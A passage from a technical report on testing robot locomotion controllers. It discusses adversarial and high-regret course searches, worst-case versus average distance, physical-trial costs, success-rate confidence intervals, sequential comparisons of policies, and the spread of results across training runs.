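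The engineer also has to check that the course can be passed. Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019), in *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, searched for layouts in which four simulated agents would gather few resources. The search found a layout that reduced the agents' average reward from 0.61 to 0.05. This layout spread the resources out so that they grew back more slowly, which would have lowered the reward of any agents, however good.

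One remedy is to search for high regret instead of low reward. The regret of a policy π on a course c is

$$\text{regret}(\pi, c) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', c) - J(\pi, c)$$

where J(π, c) is the policy's expected return on that course, and the maximum is over all possible policies. A wall that no robot can climb produces little regret, because even the best policy earns little there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* (2025) illustrates the idea with a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which usually lies in the top-left corner. Ordinary training could produce a mouse that just runs to the corner, since mazes that expose the mistake are rare. A search for high regret moves the cheese elsewhere, where a better mouse would still find it. For a hurdle course, a specialist can show that the course is passable, and its return gives a minimum for the best possible one.

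The effort needed to find a failure also matters, because a weakness that a volunteer finds in a minute is more worrying than one that takes days of computing to find, at least if nobody is attacking the robot on purpose. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to use joysticks to topple a robot run by the simple blind controller, and only three succeeded.

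A search that finds no failures should be reported with the same details, because the search may have been weak. DeepMind noted in 2019 that stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of some seemingly robust models to nearly zero. The retrained ANYmal controller withstood one new attack policy, but a better one might still make the robot fall.

### Using the worst case alongside the average

The robots from the worked example show what we can learn from each number. The averages below are for courses where one obstacle in ten is tall. The worst case is the shortest distance a robot covers on any possible course.

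| Robot | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 16 m | 16 m |
| Fast | 22.8 m | 4 m |
| Adapting | 29.2 m | 16 m |
| High-stepping, at a steady 1.46 m/s | 29.2 m | 29.2 m |

The fast robot's average looks respectable, but its worst case shows the problem. The worst case also stays the same however rare tall obstacles become, as long as they can still occur. But the slow and adapting robots have the same worst case, although the adapting one covers nearly twice the distance on average. The worst-case distance doesn't show how often it occurs, either. The fast robot's worst case, 4 metres, occurs on one course in ten, while the adapting robot's, 16 metres, occurs only when its first four obstacles are all tall, which happens on one course in 10,000.

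Engineers can recover an average from a search by correcting for the courses it favoured. If course c has probability p(c) in ordinary testing and q(c) in the search, the estimated failure rate over n runs is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(c_i)}{q(c_i)}\,f_i$$

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the search picks a kind of course 500 times as often as it would normally occur, each failure there counts as 1/500. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed about 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability. Random testing needed about 510,000. The correction works only if the search still tries every kind of course on which the robot can fail.

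Improving a controller's worst case can lower its average performance. Everett and colleagues trained new agents for a simulated racing game only on tracks where crashes were likely. The crash rate fell from 0.11 to 0.04, and the reward fell by 5% because the agents drove more slowly. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a crash is. It also isn't clear whether the new agents adapted by slowing down before sharp corners or just drove more cautiously everywhere. A plot of speed against distance to the next corner would distinguish the two.

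The same goes for the robots in the table. The high-stepping robot never adjusts to anything, but it has the best worst case, so a search that looks only for failures would favour it. To test whether a robot adapts, an engineer can take a course the search found where the robot falls, lower the critical hurdle until the robot gets over it, and compare the last few steps before the hurdle in the two runs.

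## Trials on physical robots and how many are enough

Most of the tests described so far need a simulator because the engineer has to repeat a run with only one thing changed. Nobody can do that exactly with a physical robot, but a physical robot meets conditions that simulators leave out or get wrong.

### What hardware adds and what it costs

Real feet slip, bounce and bend in ways that a simulator only approximates. Real robots also react with a delay: if 50 milliseconds pass between a camera image and the motors' response, a robot walking at 1 metre per second will be 5 cm closer to the hurdle than it was in the image. Sensor errors can be just as large. To prepare a humanoid controller for them, Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, shifted the terrain readings by up to 5 cm during training and added up to 10 cm of random error to every height. Trials on hardware can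 also reveal that a gait works only in simulation, as with the spring-legged robot that barely moved under its learned policy.

Physical trials are limited mostly by the time they take and the damage they cause. In *Echo in the Steps*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 simulated trials per experiment with a humanoid that crosses beams and small footholds, but only ten physical trials per type of terrain. If each physical trial took two minutes, including the walk back to the start, 5,000 would take about 167 hours, not counting repairs.

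Test conditions also change over time. In trials by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a two-armed robot folded a shirt in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. After someone reorganised the lab, the same policy failed in all eight runs from those arrangements. With a true success rate of 65%, eight failures in a row would happen about once in 4,400 sets of eight runs, so eight trials were plenty to show that something had changed. The team could tell only because they had matched the starting arrangements; otherwise, harder arrangements would have explained the failures equally well.

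### A humanoid that slowed before a gap

Heyrman and colleagues' policy receives terrain heights only in a 35 cm square around each of the robot's next two predicted footfalls. A small network makes these predictions from the robot's body readings and the speed command. The widest gaps between stepping stones in training were 20 cm, but on a physical course the robot met a 55 cm gap and a 60 cm drop. It slowed down before both and lowered its body before jumping off the drop.

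No term in the reward encouraged the humanoid to slow down, and slowing lowered its score because the reward favours matching the commanded speed. Cassie's approach speed had hardly changed under a similar reward. The humanoid's slowing is therefore more interesting than it would be in a robot that could choose its own pace.

In simulation, the policy scored 84.6% on the training terrains and 83.1% on five unfamiliar ones, averaged over five training runs with 1,000 episodes per terrain. A policy with the complete terrain map scored 81.6% and 80.8%. The score is the distance the robot covered as a share of the distance it would have covered at exactly the commanded speed, so a robot that sensibly slows down before every gap loses points. The robot fell in 3.3% of episodes on the training terrains, which accounts for at most about 3 of the 15 points the policy lost there. The small drop on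 unfamiliar terrain is encouraging, though one of those terrains, a series of long, gentle waves, may be easy. On unfamiliar 35 cm gaps, the policy scored 77.7%.

Heyrman and colleagues hypothesize that the robot slowed because the policy's limited view left it uncertain about the terrain. This is plausible, since a 55 cm gap is wider than either square, so neither square can contain both edges. But the robot might instead slow down whenever the ground drops away near a predicted footfall, whatever the width of the gap, or whenever the heights look unlike those in training.

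To test whether the robot adjusts its speed to the width of the gap, the team could set the width to 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55 cm, keep the gap's position and the speed command the same, and plot the robot's speed over the last metre before the gap. Slowing by the same amount at every width would be general caution, while slowing more for wider gaps would be a response to the width. That response would count as adaptation if it also got the robot across more often.

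The terrain map is only data in the robot's computer, so the team could write a false gap into it while the robot walks on a flat floor, with little risk of damage. To test their explanation, they could also add random errors to the map of a flat floor without adding a gap. If the robot slows down there too, uncertainty is probably enough to cause the slowdown.

Ten crossings at each of two gap widths would be enough to measure the difference in the robot's speed to within about 0.05 metres per second, if its speed at a given width varies by about 0.05 metres per second from one crossing to the next.

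### How uncertain a success rate is

Success rates need far more trials, because each trial provides only a yes or a no. If a robot succeeds in a share p̂ of N trials, the usual 95% interval is approximately

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})}{N}}$$

A 95% confidence interval contains the true success rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. With 50 trials and 50% success, the margin is plus or minus 14 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many trials.

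The formula works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. The table applies Wilson's version, which handles these cases better, to results from earlier in this report.

| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| Simulated humanoid running up 15 cm stairs, 9 of 30 | 17% to 48% |
| *HC2Robot*, hardest course, 17 of 20 | 64% to 95% |
| *HC2Robot*, easiest course, 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |
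| Lyu and colleagues' humanoid, 98 of 100 | 93% to 99% |

The harder course may well have caused more failures in *HC2Robot*, but the two results don't establish this. If three failures fell at random among the 40 runs, all three would land on the same course about 23% of the time.

The earlier rule for finding rare failures also works in reverse. If a robot doesn't fall in N trials, its fall rate could still be as high as about 3/N, which is 3% after a hundred trials. The rule is less exact for ten trials, where the limit is about 26%.

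This assumes that the trials are independent and the conditions stay the same. The shirt-folding robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 43% to 82%, but the same policy then scored zero in the reorganised lab. More trials before the move would have narrowed the interval but would not have made it a better guide to performance afterwards.

### Comparing two policies

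Comparing two policies is harder, because both success rates are uncertain. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, ran two robot-arm policies 100 times each on placing a carrot on a plate. One succeeded 76 times and the other 68 times. The difference of 8 points, plus or minus about 12, was too uncertain to establish which policy was better. If the true rates were 76% and 68%, the team calculates that about 500 trials of each policy would be needed. They say the usual number is 10 to 60.

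Running more trials and testing again whenever a result is unclear makes it more likely that an engineer will report a difference that doesn't exist. If two policies are equally good and the engineer tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of this error rises from 5% to about 19%.

Snyder and colleagues' method lets the engineer check after every trial without this penalty. The engineer first fixes the largest number of trials and the acceptable risk of a false positive. A program works out, for every stage of the test, which pairs of success counts justify stopping. It spreads the risk evenly across the trials, so with a limit of 500 trials and a total risk of 5%, each trial adds 0.01 percentage points. In a towel-folding comparison, one policy succeeded in 56% of its 50 trials and the other in 92%. The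 method would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials of each policy, depending on the trial limit. In the carrot comparison, it made no decision, which is not evidence that the policies were equally good.

That method handles only success and failure. In a follow-up, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to any measure with known limits, such as partial progress or smoothness. After rescaling the measure to run from 0 to 1, they keep a running total of the evidence that starts at 1 and changes with each pair of trials:

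$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\bigl(1 + \xi\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\bigr)$$

Here r₁ and r₀ are the two results, and ξ is a number from 0 to 1 that the program sets using only earlier trials. If r₁ is no higher than r₀ on average, X has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The engineer can therefore stop the trials when X reaches 20. On existing robot data, this method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials.

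The same calculation could compare one robot in two conditions. For Heyrman and colleagues' humanoid, r₁ could be the approach speed before a narrow gap and r₀ the speed before a wide one, both limited to between 0 and 1 metre per second. If the robot were always 0.3 metres per second slower before the wide gap and ξ were 1, X would grow by 30% with each pair and pass 20 after 12 pairs. A real test would need somewhat more pairs because ξ starts at 0.

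### Episodes and training runs

As with Cassie's controllers, repeated trials of one trained network are weak evidence of how another training run would perform. Someone deciding whether to use a particular robot mainly needs more trials of its network, while someone recommending a training method needs more training runs.

With K training runs and N test episodes of each, the standard error of the average is

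$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{KN}}$$

where σ_run is the spread of true success rates between runs and σ_ep the spread between episodes. Suppose the success rate is about 50%, so that σ_ep is about 50 points, and σ_run is 10 points. Three runs with 1,000 episodes each give a standard error of 5.8 points. Ten times as many episodes leave it at 5.8. Doubling the number of training runs brings it down to 4.1.

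Training runs take a lot of computation, so researchers usually do only a few. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that 3 to 10 were typical. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, and calculated that a reliable median score would take 50 to 100 runs. Because few teams could do that many, Agarwal and colleagues recommended statistics that work better with a handful of runs, which are now widely used.

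One is the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A few extreme results then can't dominate the average. Another is the performance profile, a curve showing the share of runs that score above each possible value τ:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} I[y_k > \tau]$$

where y_k is the score of run k, and I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

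The interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, can hide the runs that an engineer should worry about. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated tasks. On one, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the runs failed. Suppose that 30 runs out of 100 score 0 and the other 70 score 800. The ordinary mean is 560, but the interquartile mean is 720. With 25 failed runs, the interquartile mean would be 800, the same as with none. The standard deviation doesn't help much. The mean plus or minus one standard deviation runs from 193 to 927, which excludes every failed run and includes scores that no run reached.

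Tanaka and Mahmood also object to confidence intervals as a measure of variation, because the intervals shrink as runs accumulate even though training is no more reliable. They prefer the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which is 0 to 800 in this example. A performance profile for this one task would also show the failures, as a curve that starts at 70%. But researchers often pool many tasks in one profile, which makes it hard to pick out the tasks on which training fails.

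These statistics are all calculated from scores, so they can't distinguish a robot that always steps high from one that adapts. That requires measuring the behaviour in each training run, for instance by plotting each network's foot height against hurdle height. Small samples limit this evidence too. If three runs out of three produce a robot that adapts, up to 63% of further runs might still produce one that doesn't.

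### Better physical tests

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend several practices for trials on hardware besides writing the success criteria beforehand and judging blind:

- Match the starting conditions for all policies, for example by overlaying a reference photograph on the camera image, and test the policies in the same session.
- Report the number of trials, when they took place, and how the conditions relate to those in training.
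- Give a statistical analysis along with the percentages.
- Record which parts of the task the robot completed, how smoothly it moved, and how it failed.

Their own test of two policies that put an energy bar on a tray shows why the last of these matters. One succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and the other in 14, so the success rates did not distinguish them. But in six of its seven failures, the first policy failed to grasp the bar or dropped it. The second picked up the bar every time, and in all six of its failures it then moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. An engineer would look for different faults in the two policies, and a user might well prefer one kind of failure to the other.

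*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks and scenes instead of setting standard conditions. All of them used the same type of robot arm. A server assigned each evaluator two policies at random without naming them. The evaluator ran both from closely matched starting positions, scored their progress from 0 to 100, and said which was better and why. The project collected 612 comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 episodes.

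*RoboArena*'s pairwise comparisons reproduced the full ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 were enough for a good match. The check somewhat favours *RoboArena* because the full ranking came from the same scenes and evaluators as the comparisons. Still, the conventional test covered few scenes, so it isn't surprising that it predicted performance elsewhere less well.

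This design makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, as Atreya and colleagues acknowledge, which is a serious drawback for testing adaptation. If a hundred laboratories each sent a walking robot over a hurdle of their choice, the results could rank the robots very well without showing whether any of them adjusted its step to the hurdle.

### What current papers do

*RoboArena* follows much of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' advice, including blind judging, matched starts and written explanations. Mensah and Kress-Gazit's tool makes another part of that advice easier to follow by measuring how narrowly a run meets a requirement. It works with nine simulation environments, but a physical robot would first need sensors or classifiers to supply the information that the simulations provide.

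Papers on walking robots follow the advice unevenly. Lee and colleagues report the spread over three training runs in simulation and measure how accurately the feet land. They also describe how the robot fails, such as by crossing its legs on staggered footholds. For the physical robot, they report only success rates from ten trials per terrain. Heyrman and colleagues define success exactly, count falls separately and plot the physical robot's speed along the course, which shows that it slowed before the gap. But they don't say how many physical trials they ran, so readers can't tell whether it did so every time or only in the plotted run.
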